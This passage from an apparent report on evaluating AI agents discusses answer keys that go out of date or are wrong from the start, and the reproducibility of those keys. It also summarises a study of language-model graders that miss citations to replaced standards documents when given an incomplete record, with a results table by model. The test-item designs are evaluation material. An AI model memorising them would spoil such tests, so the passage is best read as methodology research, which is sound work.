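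The evidence from He and colleagues covers only four kinds of fault in two simulated businesses. Their comparisons between early and late evidence are also descriptive, because the agents that looked early may differ in other ways from those that didn't.

### Answer keys that expire

The answers in a test for stale assumptions can themselves go out of date. In December 2026, the correct answer to "Which datum is official for heights in Iowa?" is NAVD 88, but that will change after the federal vote. If the question has no date, the test will eventually penalise agents that answer correctly. The tester can add a date to the question so that its answer stays the same, and give the item an expiry date as a reminder to check it again.

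The answer can also depend on software. If the tester calculates the key with PROJ and a later release chooses a different transformation, the stored distance and the agent's distance may no longer agree. The tester should keep the script that produced the key and the version of PROJ it used, and rerun them before each use. Gurram similarly replayed 10,396 stored tool results, and all of them came out the same.

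Some answer keys are wrong from the beginning. Gurram found that the answer key, a stored sequence of calls, contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks, often because the program that wrote the tasks had drawn a product number or date twice and got two different values. The agents' accuracy was 46.8% when scored against answers derived from the questions, but would have been 27.5% against the stored sequences.

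When newer models have read about a change during training, the test item for that change measures whether they use what they know. This is still worth measuring, but the scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. The tester should record each model's knowledge cutoff and keep adding items based on recent changes.

### Graders that don't check the date

Many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers. In November 2026, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested whether such graders notice that an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. The study used 48 replacements among the numbered documents that define internet standards. For each one, the researchers wrote a wrong answer that cites the old document after its replacement, and three correct answers:

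- one that cites the new document
- one that cites the old document on a date before the replacement existed
- one that cites a different old document, which a newer one has amended but not replaced

A grader got credit only if it gave the right reason, that another document had replaced the cited one. The test also included correct answers, to catch graders that rely on shortcuts. In a pilot, a smaller open model flagged almost every old citation whatever the date, and it would have looked excellent if the test had included only wrong answers.

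The graders saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. In some runs, they also saw a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, they caught nearly every wrong answer, but a simple lookup would have done the same. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so that the record listed 24 replaced documents as still in force.

| Grader | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
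|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Every grader did worse with the extra information. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Warning that the record was incomplete, or presenting the line as an unverified note, restored most of the lost catches for the three larger models but also brought back false alarms on amended documents.

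The graders may also have judged by how similar the documents looked. Every amended document they wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer one, and summaries of replaced documents resemble those of the newer documents much more closely than summaries of amended documents do. The study covers one collection of documents, and its researchers do not claim that all graders behave this way.

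Graders also fail when their answer key omits the correct values. The reference answers in Gurram's tasks were descriptions such as "Event deleted". A panel of three models grading against these descriptions estimated that the planted error raised the error rate by 2.5 points, while a program that compared the agent's answers with the tools' actual output measured an increase of 22.0 points.

For the gas joint, ordinary code can grade the distance and the digging decision. Grading whether the agent noticed the change is harder, because someone has to read what the agent wrote. When He and colleagues gave a model the full description of each fault and asked whether the agent had relied on it, the model wrongly said yes in 16 of 20 runs where the agent had not. A tester who uses a model to judge noticing should therefore have people grade a sample that includes unchanged episodes, and should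 give the model the coordinates of the marks in both layers as well as the answer key.
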